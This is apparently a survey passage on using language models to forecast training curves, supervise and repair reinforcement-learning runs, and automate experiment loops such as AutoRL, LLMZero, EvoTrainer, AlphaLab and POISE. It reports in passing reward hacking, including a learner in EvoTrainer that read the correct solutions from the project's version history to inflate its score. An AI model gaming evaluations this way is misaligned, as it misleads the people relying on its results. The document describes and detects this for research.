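On the pretraining sweeps, the forecasts cut the total training budget by 33.5 and 42.6 per cent compared with keeping the leaders. These figures depend on ten sweeps and a convenient cutoff. On the Marin sweeps, GPT-5.6 Sol's average shortfall was 1.0 per cent, right at the limit, and the margin of error reaches 2.3 per cent. When every method continued a quarter of the runs, no forecaster did significantly better on any group of sweeps than keeping the leaders.

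The forecasts gave no advantage on fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In the main reinforcement-learning set, the run that led at 20 per cent was the eventual winner or very close to it, so a forecast could do little except make the choice worse. The additional set left more room for improvement, because continuing only the leader fell short by 30 per cent of the range, but GPT-5.6 Sol's choice fell short by 37 per cent.

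### Why a skilled forecaster can stop the wrong run

The skill score measures how close a forecast is to the outcome, but choosing between runs depends on their order. Suppose two runs have losses of 2.5 and 2.6 at the cutoff and will end at 2.0 and 2.1. A forecaster that predicts 2.3 and 2.4 is off by 0.3 on each run, for a skill of only 0.4, but it picks the right run. Another that predicts 2.06 and 2.04 is off by only 0.06 on each, for a skill of 0.88, but it picks the wrong run.

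The results were similar on the Marin pretraining sweeps. Claude Opus 5 had a higher skill than GPT-5.6 Sol (0.80 against 0.75) but was worse at choosing a single run to continue. Its choice fell short of the best run by an average of 19 per cent of the range, compared with 1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Zhao and colleagues simulated forecasters with different kinds of error to see how much skill a forecaster needs to choose well. Repeating the last value makes similar errors on all the runs of a sweep, because they are all still improving. A forecaster that only shrinks these errors needs a skill of 0.6 to choose a single run safely on the Marin sweeps and 0.3 on the DCLM sweeps. If its errors are independent from run to run, it needs about 0.95 on both. Most of the real forecasters behaved like those with independent errors.

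Asking a model to compare runs directly may work better than asking it to forecast each one separately. In a replay of 24 pretraining and fine-tuning sweeps, each at three cutoffs, the current leader was the eventual winner in 51 of 72 cases. Following GPT-5.6 Sol's separate forecasts would have meant abandoning the leader in 20 of those 51. When the same model compared the leader with each challenger, it abandoned the leader in only 4, but its choices were not significantly better overall than always keeping the leader.

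These tests also simplify the decision. Each allows one choice at a fixed moment, while a real experimenter checks a run repeatedly, can extend it or restart it with other settings, and has to decide how to use the compute freed by stopping it. In reinforcement learning, the forecast is of the proxy reward, so a model that correctly predicts a steep rise earns a high skill score even if the learner achieves that rise by reward hacking. Such a run should be stopped, even though its curve makes it look the most worth continuing.

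### The progress of research agents

An AI research agent's progress can also be plotted as a curve, with the best result it has found so far against the time or money it has spent. The curve stays flat for long stretches and jumps whenever the agent has a good idea. Zhao and colleagues collected these curves from public records and asked the same models to forecast the rest of each curve from its first 5 to 20 per cent.

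For single runs, no forecaster did better than repeating the last value. Over 47 test tasks, skill was −0.11 for GPT-5.6 Sol, −0.05 for Claude Opus 5 and −0.08 for LC-PFN. The language models were too optimistic. When the best result never improved again, GPT-5.6 Sol forecast a gain in 81 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 85 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for LC-PFN. An agent that forecast its own results this way would keep working on projects that were no longer improving.

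Groups of runs on the same task were more informative. From the first 20 per cent of every run, the two language models forecast the median final result with a skill of about 0.33, the same as a simple statistical method. They were better than the other methods at ranking 100 tasks by how much the median would still improve. Their rankings had a rank correlation with the actual gains of 0.72 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.69 for Claude Opus 5, compared with 0.54 for the best other method. When the forecasters saw only the first 10 per cent of each run, that method matched Claude Opus 5.

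The ranking needed several runs per task. GPT-5.6 Sol's correlation was 0.42 with two runs and 0.63 with eight, and with only a description of the task it could not rank the tasks at all. An experimenter with many possible projects could therefore make a few short attempts at each before deciding which ones to assign more agents to. The same forecasts did not predict how much the best run on a task would still improve, which is often what researchers most want to know.

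## Diagnosing and repairing a run while it trains

An experimenter who expects a run to end badly can sometimes repair it instead of stopping it. If the cause is a broken grader or a learning rate that is too high, a repair can save most of what the learner has already learned. But the experimenter has to identify the cause first, and a learning curve rarely shows it.

### Why a live run is hard to repair

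In reinforcement learning, the learner trains on answers it writes itself. Each update changes the answers it writes next, so a fault can get worse as training continues. If repetitive answers earn reward, for example, the learner writes more of them and then trains on those. Repairs are also hard to judge because the learner keeps changing. If the score rises after a repair at step 100, it might have risen without the repair.

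Different faults can also look the same. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, planted 16 kinds of fault in 768 short training runs of a language model. Empty answers, repetitive answers and very short answers all showed up as low reward. When the fault lay in how training assigned credit to individual steps, the reward, KL divergence, entropy and answer length all looked close to normal. A classifier built for the purpose identified the fault with an F1 score of 86 per cent when the faults were obvious and 42 per cent when they were subtle. (F1 combines the share of diagnoses that are right with the share of faults found.)

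Repairs often failed even after a diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues passed each diagnosis to Qwen-Plus, a general-purpose language model, which chose new settings for another run. The new run looked healthier in 46 per cent of cases, and the median case got about 6 per cent worse. Repairs worked best on faults in tools or the environment (73 per cent) and worst on faults in the optimisation or in credit assignment (27 per cent each).

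The only real test of a repair is more training. One run described below started on 224 graphics processors, and few experimenters could afford a second copy of it without the repair for comparison. They have to judge the repair by what happens next in their only run.

### How AutoRL gets from an alarm to a change

AutoRL, a system by Tang and colleagues, divides the work among eight agents that use the same language model with different prompts and tools. The process has seven steps.

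1. Four agents called Perceptors watch the run. One follows losses, gradients and other numerical signals, and another reads the learner's answers and their rewards. The third tracks the evaluation scores, and the fourth looks for stalled or crashed jobs.

2. A Perceptor that finds a problem raises an issue, with the step and the evidence. Fixed rules cover the clear cases, such as an infinite value or a set number of evaluations without a new best score. The model judges the rest, for example whether falling entropy means collapse or ordinary learning. If nobody raises an issue, training continues.

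3. Three Proposers study the same evidence separately. The Tuner looks for adjustments to existing settings, the Innovator for different mechanisms, and the Reviewer for bugs and counterexamples. Each may propose a change or leave the recipe alone.

4. The Proposers criticise, merge and revise the proposals over at most five rounds. They can read the code, replay stored training answers and run small tests on ordinary processors, which leaves the expensive graphics processors to the learner.

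5. Each Proposer ranks the surviving proposals. With three candidates, first place earns three points, second place two and third place one. The two candidates with the most points go to a final vote.

6. An agent called the Orchestrator approves, rejects or postpones the winner, or asks for more evidence. In one case it turned down a unanimous recommendation to change the entropy setting because the scores were still rising.

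7. The Orchestrator applies an approved change, either online, between two training steps, or by restarting from a checkpoint. The Perceptors then compare the run with its earlier state, and the Orchestrator can withdraw the change.

The small tests can prevent serious mistakes. One proposal was meant to remove a penalty for answers that hit the length limit. The Reviewer found that if a lookup failed, the new code would also drop the penalty for repetition, and the Tuner rewrote it. Tang and colleagues later replayed both versions on invented examples. A repetitive answer should have scored 0.3, but the first version gave it 1.0, the same as a clean answer. Tests like this can show whether the code works as intended, but not whether the change will help the model learn.

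### One repair from symptom to result

The easiest repair to follow comes from a run that trained the language model LongCat-Flash-Lite to solve software tasks. Training stopped at step 9, and three more times around steps 18 and 19, because of NaN ("not a number") values, which a computer returns when a calculation has no valid result. Each time, training resumed from a saved checkpoint.

After a fifth NaN at step 22, AutoRL changed the numerical settings, including the limit on the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities. It lowered the limit on the logarithm of this ratio from 5 to 3, which reduced the largest allowed ratio from about 148 to about 20, and added a separate limit of 5 on spikes in the ratio itself. This recovery took almost five hours, and the next NaN came one step later.

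AutoRL then lowered the learning rate from 5 millionths to 2 millionths and switched parts of the calculation to a more precise number format. One of the precision options was incompatible with the rest of the code, and the run crashed again. AutoRL removed that option, kept the other changes, and resumed from checkpoint 22.

This time the repair seemed to work. The run had produced six NaNs in its first 23 steps, but produced only one more before it ended at step 79. Without an unrepaired copy for comparison, nobody can be sure the repair was the reason. The record also doesn't show which of the changes helped, or whether a lower learning rate alone would have been enough.

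### Against a fixed recipe and a general coding agent

Tang and colleagues report four experiments, with a single training run in each arm. In the main comparison, they trained two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on mathematics problems. One arm kept its GRPO recipe fixed. In another, OpenAI's general coding agent Codex supervised the run, and in the third AutoRL did. Codex and AutoRL both used GPT-6.1 Sol. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

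| Test (number of problems) | 1.7B: fixed | 1.7B: Codex | 1.7B: AutoRL | 4B: fixed | 4B: Codex | 4B: AutoRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 26.7 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 21.7 | 18.3 | 30.0 | 45.0 | 43.3 | 56.7 |
| HMMT 2025 (30) | 18.3 | 11.7 | 18.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| Beyond AIME (100) | 11.0 | 12.0 | 12.5 | 26.0 | 25.0 | 32.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (400) | 8.6 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 27.0 | 16.1 | 36.8 |
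| MMLU-Pro (1,000) | 34.1 | 25.6 | 44.9 | 57.9 | 37.7 | 59.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (198) | 22.6 | 32.2 | 34.3 | 44.7 | 45.3 | 47.2 |
| MBPP (500) | 11.0 | 32.0 | 40.1 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 65.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard (350) | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 6.8 |

The first five tests cover mathematics, the next two cover general knowledge and science, and the last two cover programming. With the larger learner, AutoRL scored highest on all nine. With the smaller one, Codex scored slightly higher than AutoRL on AIME 2024 and IMO-AnswerBench, and AutoRL tied with the fixed recipe on HMMT. Some of the large gaps arose partly because the other methods made the learner worse. On the programming test MBPP, the smaller learner scored 33.2 before training, 11.0 after training with the fixed recipe, and 40.1 after training with AutoRL.

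The scores on the four smallest tests are weaker evidence because their 190 problems were also used to monitor the runs, with two answers per problem at each evaluation. For the larger learner, the scores in the table add up to 158 correct answers out of 380 for AutoRL, 122 for Codex and 119 for the fixed recipe. These totals exactly match each run's highest monitoring score, so the table seems to report each run's peak on the test itself. AutoRL's run was also evaluated every five steps and the fixed run only every ten, which gave AutoRL more chances of a lucky peak.

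AutoRL's learner is still ahead in a fairer comparison. At step 190, it solved 37.9 per cent of the monitoring problems, against 30.3 per cent for the fixed run. On IMO-AnswerBench, which was not part of the monitoring set, the gap is almost ten points. The gains outside mathematics are between one and three points, which could easily be luck in a single run.

The reason AutoRL beat Codex is less clear. Codex restarted training to apply every change and went back to earlier checkpoints four times. It used 122 steps of its 273-step budget to repeat earlier training, while AutoRL repeated none. AutoRL's ability to change settings online may therefore explain much of the difference, and its eight specialised roles may explain little. Tang and colleagues did not test Codex with the same online controls or AutoRL with fewer roles.

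AutoRL's performance depended heavily on the underlying model. Its highest monitoring score fell from 41.6 to 32.9 per cent when GLM-5.2 replaced GPT-6.1 Sol. The fixed recipe had reached 31.3 per cent, only six fewer correct answers out of 380 than AutoRL with GLM-5.2.

### A flawed grader

In the second experiment, Tang and colleagues gave LongCat-Flash-Lite a deliberately poor recipe for learning mathematics, with a crude grader and no KL penalty. GLM-5.2 supervised the AutoRL run, while another run kept the recipe unchanged.

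A crude grader can bias training against correct answers as well as add noise. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, but the grader rejects two of them because they are written as "45°" and the reference is "45". Under GRPO, only the two accepted answers get a positive advantage, so the update makes the two rejected correct answers less likely, just as it does the wrong ones.

AutoRL repaired several such faults while training continued. At step 3 it corrected how the grader matched multiple-choice options and read answers with several parts. At step 6 it fixed how the grader compared answers with several values, at step 10 how the grader read mathematical notation and degree signs, and at step 38 how the grader handled spaces and units. AutoRL also added a KL penalty of 0.001 at step 22 and raised it to 0.01 at step 27.

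Accuracy started at 65.5 per cent. By step 64 it had risen to 73.2 per cent with AutoRL and fallen to 56.1 per cent with the fixed recipe. Each evaluation again used 380 answers, so sampling error can't explain the 17-point gap.

The experiment shows that a released model can find and fix grader faults during training, and that doing so is far better than leaving them in place. It does not show how AutoRL compares with a competent person, who would probably have intervened as the unmodified run got worse. The separate effects of the grader repairs and the KL penalty are also unknown, because no run had only one of them.

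### A plateau

The third experiment examines the Qwen3-4B run from the main comparison in more detail, so it does not add independent evidence. AutoRL monitored the run for 100 steps without changing anything, while accuracy levelled off at no more than 29.7 per cent. It then fixed the grader's handling of answer options at step 101, and introduced an entropy bonus, which rewards the learner for varying its choices. It had raised the bonus twice by step 129. From step 111 it also deducted 0.02 from the reward for wrong answers that repeated themselves.

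Accuracy rose from 29.2 per cent at step 130 to 32.9 at step 135, and peaked at 41.6 at step 180. The fixed run never exceeded 31.3 in the same period. Tang and colleagues suggest that the higher entropy bonus and the earlier grader repair together helped. That is plausible, but AutoRL made at least five changes before the rise and three more before the peak. A second run with the higher entropy bonus as its only change would have helped to separate their effects.

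### Two weeks with eleven failures

The fourth experiment, the coding run with the NaN problem, lasted 14.7 days and failed eleven times: seven times with NaN, once because of the incompatible number format, and three times because a worker process or communication between machines broke down. The share of software tasks solved on the first attempt rose from 52.3 per cent to a peak of 65.1 and ended at 63.2.

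Seven of the eleven recoveries were plain restarts from a checkpoint, which took between 37 and 46 minutes each and which a short script could also perform. In another, an agent started a replacement job. Only three involved changing the settings. The eleven recoveries took about 14 hours in total, or 4 per cent of the run.

Tang and colleagues had no comparison run and do not state how many test tasks they used. The result shows that the agents could keep a difficult run going for two weeks. It is unknown how much of the improvement came from the agents' supervision, since ordinary training with automatic restarts might have achieved much of it.

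### What the agents proposed and what reached the run

Tang and colleagues sorted everything the Proposers suggested during the Qwen3-4B run.

| Kind of change | Proposed | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Grader and data repairs | 110 | 10 |
| Parameter settings | 12 | 9 |
| Additions to the reward | 5 | 1 |
| Extra logging | 1 | 0 |
| New learning rules | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 131 | 20 |

The agents held 168 discussions. The Proposers suggested no action in about three quarters of their opening statements. The discussions produced 51 recommendations for new changes, of which the Orchestrator approved 28, postponed 21 and rejected two. Twenty changes reached the learner, and the Orchestrator later withdrew four of them. The table's adoption rates are hard to compare because the Proposers merged similar suggestions, so one adopted repair may stand for several of the 110.

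All three new learning rules would have changed which parts of an answer most influence the update. One failed its small tests because it depended on how the software packed answers and did nothing when the advantages were all equal. The other two would have given extra weight to tokens with positive advantages or high entropy. The Proposers chose instead to adjust the entropy bonus, which did not require a restart.

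Tang and colleagues treat this as a limit of current agents, which they think tune and repair well but do not produce fundamental innovations. There is some support for this view, since only three of the 131 proposals concerned the learning rule, and one of those was faulty.

But the review process would probably have blocked a good rule too. The Proposers rank candidates partly by risk, reversibility and disruption to training, and a new learning rule does badly on all three. The small tests can expose a bug but can't show that a rule learns better, so a new rule reaches the vote with weak evidence. Two of the three rules lost to a safer option without being tried.

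This caution makes sense for a single run that takes a lot of compute, and a person in charge of it would probably not have replaced the learning rule halfway through either. To find out whether the models lack good ideas, someone would have to try the rejected rules in separate runs that take little compute, as systems that search for new learning rules do.

### Trying a repair on a branch

LLMZero (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, *LLMZERO*, 2026) saves checkpoints and builds a tree of training phases, so it can undo a bad repair by returning to an earlier checkpoint, losing only one branch. At each branch, a language model reads the measurements and plots from an earlier phase, diagnoses the problem, and picks new settings and a checkpoint to resume from. Every 15 minutes, another model call compares the current phase with the best one so far and may stop the current one.

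One search, on questions about sheet music, shows the benefit. The learner got 70.0 per cent of the validation questions right after the first phase. The model then tightened several settings at once, and accuracy fell to 67.2 per cent. It noted that the score had stalled while the KL loss kept rising, and that the learner's updates had become too conservative. It loosened the settings again, which raised accuracy to 83.0 per cent, and a final phase reached 87.0 per cent.

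Fang and colleagues checked every observation in the diagnoses behind their best results and found them all correct. Eleven of the 13 changes to settings improved the validation score. But these figures cover only the path that led to the best result for each task, and a path full of bad diagnoses would be unlikely to do so.

The models regularly confused two quantities with similar names, the share of policy updates that hit the clipping limit and the share of answers that hit the length limit, so a person wrote an explanation of every measurement for the prompt.

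The diagnosis itself seems to matter. In tests with a smaller learner, the full system reached 61.5 per cent, compared with 49.5 when the model was given the reward but not entropy, KL or the other signals. Replacing Claude Opus 4.8 with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered the result to 39.5, below the 44.0 of ordinary training without search. Each figure comes from a single search and 200 test questions.

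Fang and colleagues also compared LLMZero with an agent that planned its own work. LLMZero scored 2 to 4 points higher on four tasks with 500 test questions each. Its model calls cost 48 dollars in total, while the agent's cost 3,545 dollars because it processed its whole conversation history for every decision. But LLMZero trained for at least 4,159 processor-hours per task, and the agent for at most 709. If a processor-hour costs more than about 25 cents, LLMZero's extra training costs more than it saves on model calls.

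A repair found on one task can also serve as a fixed schedule for others. Fang and colleagues reused the settings from the sheet-music search on three other tasks without new diagnosis. Compared with a fresh search on each task, the reused schedule scored slightly higher in chemistry (41.3 against 40.5), almost the same on general science, and much lower on biomedical questions (36.2 against 42.6).

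### Limiting what the model may change

Rao and Advani (2026), in *AI Training Manager*, keep to a single live run but restrict what the model can change. Before training, a person lists the settings the model may adjust, each with an overall range and a limit on how far it can move in one decision. GPT-5.4 reads the measurements and decides what to do, a smaller model turns the decision into a structured command, and ordinary software rejects any command that breaks the limits. Training continues while the models work.

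Rao and Advani's main test used a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. They made two bad versions of the training recipe. The aggressive version had a learning rate ten times too high and a weak collision penalty, while the cautious version had a learning rate ten times too low and a strong collision penalty. The table shows the share of final test episodes in which the arm reached the target safely, averaged over three runs per condition.

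| Recipe | Left alone | With the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.121 | 0.764 |
| Cautious | 0.413 | 0.705 |
| Healthy | 0.695 | not tested |

Given the same prompt, the manager lowered the learning rate and raised the collision penalty in the aggressive runs, and raised the learning rate in the cautious ones. Each condition had three runs and the effects were large, so the evidence that the model helped is stronger than in any of AutoRL's comparisons. But the faults were much cruder than most that experimenters encounter.

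A record of past changes seems to prevent overreaction. In one additional run, the manager had no record of its earlier decisions or their effects. It intervened at all 24 opportunities, compared with an average of 14 in the ordinary runs, and often made another change before the previous one could take effect. The arm's success rate was 0.656 instead of 0.764.

Such limits prevent extreme settings, but a bad change can lie well within them. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTrainer*, describe one. Their system uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to supervise learners that fix software bugs. To discourage long, aimless attempts, it multiplied the reward by

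1 − 0.3 × (turns used / turns allowed).

The factor never falls below 0.7. The learner also received partial credit, which in one version stayed at about 0.9 even when the bug was not fixed, so it lost almost nothing by giving up at once. Within 175 steps, its attempts shrank from an average of 36.5 turns to one, and the share of bugs fixed fell from 24.7 per cent to zero. A parallel branch without the factor did not collapse.

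EvoTrainer makes its changes between runs. People approve each launch and confirm which version the next one builds on, and the model does the analysis in between. In one case, a learner appeared to fix 48.8 per cent of bugs, far more than any other version. The model detected unusual commands in the episodes and found that the learner was reading the correct solutions in the project's version history. With the history removed, the score was 31.0 per cent.

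The model also found a grader fault that looked like poor programming by the learner. The grader gave no reward to answers with an unfinished reasoning or code section. Of 700 sampled answers, 352 left both sections unfinished, and all of these were at least 18,000 tokens long, close to the limit of 20,480. The learner had run out of tokens, so EvoTrainer raised the limit before changing the reward.

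On 77 bug-fixing tasks, the final 9-billion-parameter learner solved 38.2 per cent, compared with 33.8 per cent for the best recipe Chen and colleagues had developed by hand. With a smaller learner, and on programming problems, they found no clear difference from their own recipes. They trained each version only once. People approved every launch, so the results don't show how well the model would do alone.

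### When simple rules are enough

Unlike AutoRL, *Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026) makes no model calls during training. Every 15 minutes, a script checks whether the training process still exists and whether the GPU is busy, and saves the last 50 lines of the log. The language model plans the experiment and writes the code, and is called again only when training has ended.

Zhang argues that a language model contributes nothing useful during a run. Zhang's system completed more than 500 experiment cycles in over 30 days across four projects, with a person giving new directions every three to five days. A short trial run before each launch caught faults in 18 per cent of planned experiments, and fewer than 3 per cent crashed afterwards. Model calls cost roughly 8 to 16 cents a day, whereas querying a model every five minutes during training would have cost an estimated 50 cents per eight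 hours.

Whether those 50 cents are worth spending depends on how much the run costs. Suppose one run in twenty develops a fault that a model would notice halfway through, and that stopping it then saves half the cost. For a run that costs 20 dollars, the expected saving is 0.05 × 10 = 0.50 dollars, which just covers the checks. For a run that costs 20,000 dollars, it is 500 dollars. Waiting for the end loses little in experiments like Zhang's, which lasted hours on a single processor, but could lose far more in a run like AutoRL's coding run, which lasted two weeks on a large cluster.

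Whether a language model is useful also depends on the kind of fault. A script can detect a dead process, a NaN or a KL value above a fixed limit, and restart the run from a checkpoint. AutoRL itself uses fixed rules for the most obvious signals. The language models tested in the TEA LEAVES benchmark predicted failures from curves no better than decision trees did. Rao and Advani concede that a purpose-built controller is simpler, cheaper and probably more reliable when the fault and its remedy are known in advance.

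Rules are much worse at catching a fault that nobody has anticipated, especially one that raises the score. The learner that read the solutions in the version history would have passed every check in Zhang's script. A one-line rule can now search each episode for the commands it used, but someone had to read the episodes first to know what to look for.

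## Running a series of experiments: search, new methods and reliable records

An experimenter rarely stops after one run. The experimenter uses the result to choose a change to the recipe, tests it in the next run, and keeps or discards it before trying another. If each run is short enough, an experimenter model can repeat this cycle hundreds of times with nobody watching. It may explore different ideas or only adjust numerical settings. People will know what it did mainly from the records it leaves.

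### Karpathy's loop and its greedy rule

Several recent systems copy or compete with autoresearch, a small project that Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. Its agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model briefly and measures how well it predicts text held back from training. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) adapts autoresearch to run on a single graphics processor, with each trial taking about six minutes. These experiments use pretraining, not reinforcement learning, but the cycle would be the same for either.

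The measure is bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of the text, so lower is better:

bits per byte = (loss per token / ln 2) × (number of tokens / number of bytes).

Converting loss to bits per byte allows a fair comparison between models whose tokens differ in length. Suppose model A has a loss of 3.0 per token and its tokens average 4.5 bytes, while model B has a loss of 2.4 and its tokens average 3 bytes. B has the lower loss per token, but A is better, with 0.96 bits per byte against B's 1.15.

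The loop follows a greedy rule. The agent keeps a change and builds on it if it beats the best score so far, and otherwise reverts it. This rule discards any change that helps only in combination with a later one. It also keeps changes that score well by chance. If 50 changes in a row had no effect, random variation between runs would still produce about 3.5 new best scores on average (½ + ⅓ + … + 1/51).

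### AlphaLab against the greedy loop

*ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this loop with a more elaborate system. In AlphaLab, an agent first explores the data and reads earlier research. Three other agents then build the evaluation code. One writes it, one checks it for errors without seeing the writer's reasoning, and one tests it. A Strategist then proposes experiments, Workers carry them out, and a shared document called the playbook collects the lessons for later agents.

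The task was to train a language model with fewer than 100 million parameters from scratch in 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaLab and the greedy loop could each run up to 50 experiments.

| System | Experimenter model | Best bits per byte | Cost of model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaLab | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.758 | about $200 |
| AlphaLab | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.869 | about $120 |
| AlphaLab | GPT-5.2 | 0.970 | about $150 |
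| Greedy loop | GPT-5.2 | 1.020 | about $50 |
| Single attempt | GPT-5.2 | 1.248 | under $1 |

With the same model, AlphaLab beat the greedy loop by 0.050. Hogan and colleagues then repeated AlphaLab's experiment phase four times from the same starting point. The five campaigns, including the original, ended at 0.964, 0.970, 1.006, 1.011 and 1.020. The worst, at 1.020, only matched the greedy loop, and the average advantage was about 0.026. The greedy loop ran only once, so how much its result would vary is unknown. It improved on its best score three times in 50 attempts, about as often as expected by chance, although this count does not measure the size of the improvements.

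The repeats also undermine another of the paper's findings. A campaign without the playbook ended at 0.994, which Hogan and colleagues count as a loss of 2.5 per cent against the first full campaign. But 0.994 is also the average of the five full campaigns, so the test doesn't show that the playbook helped. Skipping the initial exploration gave 1.091, well outside the range of the repeats, which suggests that looking at the data and the literature first helped.

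The choice of model mattered more than the choice of loop. In the same system, Claude Opus 4.6's final score was 0.21 higher than GPT-5.2's, partly because 38 per cent of GPT-5.2's experiments failed, many of them because of changes in a programming library.

A fourth campaign, with the smaller GPT-5.1-mini, produced nothing usable. The model got the conversion to bits per byte wrong, and its 33 experiments returned values between zero and infinity. It noted the mistake in its playbook, but only after using up the budget. These values were obviously wrong, but if the code had left out the ratio of tokens to bytes, every score would have looked reasonable, and the loop would have selected model B in the example above and built on it.

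### Search or tuning

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) tests the common suspicion that the model in such a loop only adjusts settings, which older software can do for less. It analyses 10,469 experiments that Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran over 27 days. The task was to recognise collisions in dashcam videos. For each experiment, the agents chose an architecture (the networks that process the frames and combine them over time), a loss function and numerical settings.

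Li separates the two kinds of choice with an analysis of variance. The experiments are grouped by architecture, and the share of the variation that architecture explains is

η² = squared differences between the group averages and the overall average / squared differences between all results and the overall average,

with both sums taken over all experiments. Suppose two runs with one architecture score 0.50 and 0.54, and two with another score 0.88 and 0.92. The overall average is 0.71 and the group averages are 0.52 and 0.90. The top of the fraction is 4 × 0.19² = 0.1444, the bottom is 0.1460, and the share is 99 per cent.

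In the dashcam experiments, architecture explained 94 per cent of the variation and the settings within an architecture explained 6 per cent. On a second collision data set, architecture explained 75 per cent, and a different network performed best. Li concludes that the agents did search for architectures.

The figure does show that the agents tried more than one architecture, since the share would otherwise be zero. But it measures how much architecture affects the results, and is little evidence of how well the agents chose. Agents picking at random would also get a high share if one option were far better than the rest, as one was here. All 100 of the best experiments used V-JEPA 2, a network pretrained on video, while 92 of the 100 worst used a network pretrained on still images. People had also written the list of 120 architectures that the agents chose from.

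A comparison with random choice is more informative about the agents. Li trained 172 configurations drawn at random from the same menu. After 50 experiments, the best random configuration had an average precision of 0.965, against 0.985 for the agents. (These figures must be on a different scale from Li's list of the best configurations, where the winner has 0.9245.) The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because their experiments are counted only from when the last of four software bugs was fixed. By then they had the results of about 7,500 earlier experiments, though the bugs had distorted some of them. The best random configurations also all used V-JEPA 2, so finding the most important option did not require reasoning about video.

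### Evolving new learning rules

A learning rule, the part of the recipe that turns rewards into changes in the learner's weights, is harder to reduce to a list of options. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents POISE, a system that searches for new learning rules, starting from GRPO. POISE picks a promising rule from an archive and gives Gemini 3 Pro that rule's results and the comments on earlier attempts. Gemini proposes several modifications, selects one, writes the code and checks that it matches the proposal. POISE then uses the new rule to train a fresh copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 5,000 mathematics problems, and Gemini writes a diagnosis of the result for the archive.

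POISE compared 63 new rules with GRPO, which scored 47.8. Twenty-four rules scored higher, with a best score of 52.5, and 38 scored lower, including one at 14.1.

The overall score weights each of two AIME competitions at 20 per cent and each of four other tests at 15 per cent. An AIME problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts is right. Each competition has 30 problems, so solving one more adds 0.67 points to the overall score. The best rule solved 13 problems instead of 8 on AIME 2025 and 16 instead of 15 on AIME 2024. The six additional problems account for about 4.0 of the 4.6 points gained. On two of the other tests, the rule did no better than GRPO.

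Xia and colleagues used this score both to guide the search and to report the result, and they ran training only once with each rule. The best of 63 noisy scores will usually overstate how well its rule works. When Jaswal and colleagues retrained with the best reward program for the robot arm, it did much worse. The best rule from POISE also needs a repeat training run, scored on new problems. Xia and colleagues say their budget limited such follow-up trials.

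The winning rule combines two ideas. The first, "analytic-variance scaling", divides each reward's distance from the group average by

√(average of the squared rewards − square of the average reward).

This is the ordinary standard deviation written in another way, and GRPO already divides by it. POISE introduced the scaling to correct an earlier rule in the same lineage, which divided by a value calculated over the whole batch, so much of the scaling restores what GRPO already did. The remaining changes are a lower limit on the divisor, a stricter penalty for badly formatted answers, and a weaker entropy bonus. Xia and colleagues attribute the gain to the combination of changes.

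The second idea, validity masking, is a real change. Suppose badly formatted answers get a reward of −1, wrong but well-formatted answers get 0, and correct answers get 1. If a group contains four badly formatted answers and four wrong but well-formatted ones, the average reward is −0.5, and GRPO gives the well-formatted wrong answers an advantage of +1, which makes them more likely. Validity masking calculates the average from well-formatted answers only and gives the others a fixed penalty, so a wrong answer no longer gets a positive advantage just because other answers in its group are badly formatted.

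The best rule descended from one that scored only 44.2, which a greedy loop would have discarded. Xia and colleagues see this as a reason to keep weaker rules that may lead to better ones. They compared 50 pairs of rules that the system had selected as parents in the same round, and in 26 of them the lower-scoring parent led to the better descendant. That supports keeping weaker rules, but a similar result would be likely if the differences in score were mostly noise.

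Instructions did affect the search. When Xia and colleagues asked for shorter answers without a loss of accuracy, four of ten further rules produced shorter answers and a higher score than GRPO. The best cut the average answer length by 29 per cent.

### New rules for robots and games

Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) evolved the whole update rule, as code, for policies that control simulated bodies (*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*). They banned several standard mechanisms, including methods that train the policy towards a learned estimate of future rewards, to push the search away from known algorithms. The language model made new rules by rewriting one component of a rule or combining two rules. For combinations, the system favoured pairs with good scores and dissimilar code.

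Each candidate required 25 training runs, with five random seeds on each of five tasks. One generation took about 30 hours on four graphics processors, and each search had ten generations. Searches with GPT-5.2 reached a fitness of 0.65 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. Searches with Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.37 to 0.47, and Sygkounas and colleagues dropped the rules these searches produced from the comparison.

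The table compares the two best evolved rules with four established algorithms (PPO, A2C, DQN and SAC) on ten tasks, five of which were not used in the search. Higher values are better for all tasks.

| Task | Best established algorithm | Better of the two evolved rules |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lunar lander | 250.1 | 260.6 |
| Mountain car | −128.1 | −105.8 |
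| Swimmer | 95.0 | 247.5 |
| Acrobot | −61.9 | −78.7 |
| Reacher | −2.05 | −2.67 |
| Pusher | −25.5 | −27.2 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,989 | 2,408 |
| Walker | 4,595 | 1,604 |

The evolved rules beat the established algorithms on three tasks, tie on two and do worse on five. Their lead on the lunar lander is smaller than the variation between seeds, but their lead on the swimmer, which was not used in the search, is large. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run. On many tasks the policies later got worse, so an experimenter would have to save that checkpoint in time. Sygkounas and colleagues also tuned the evolved rules' internal settings after the search, which gives the rules an advantage if the established algorithms ran with standard settings.

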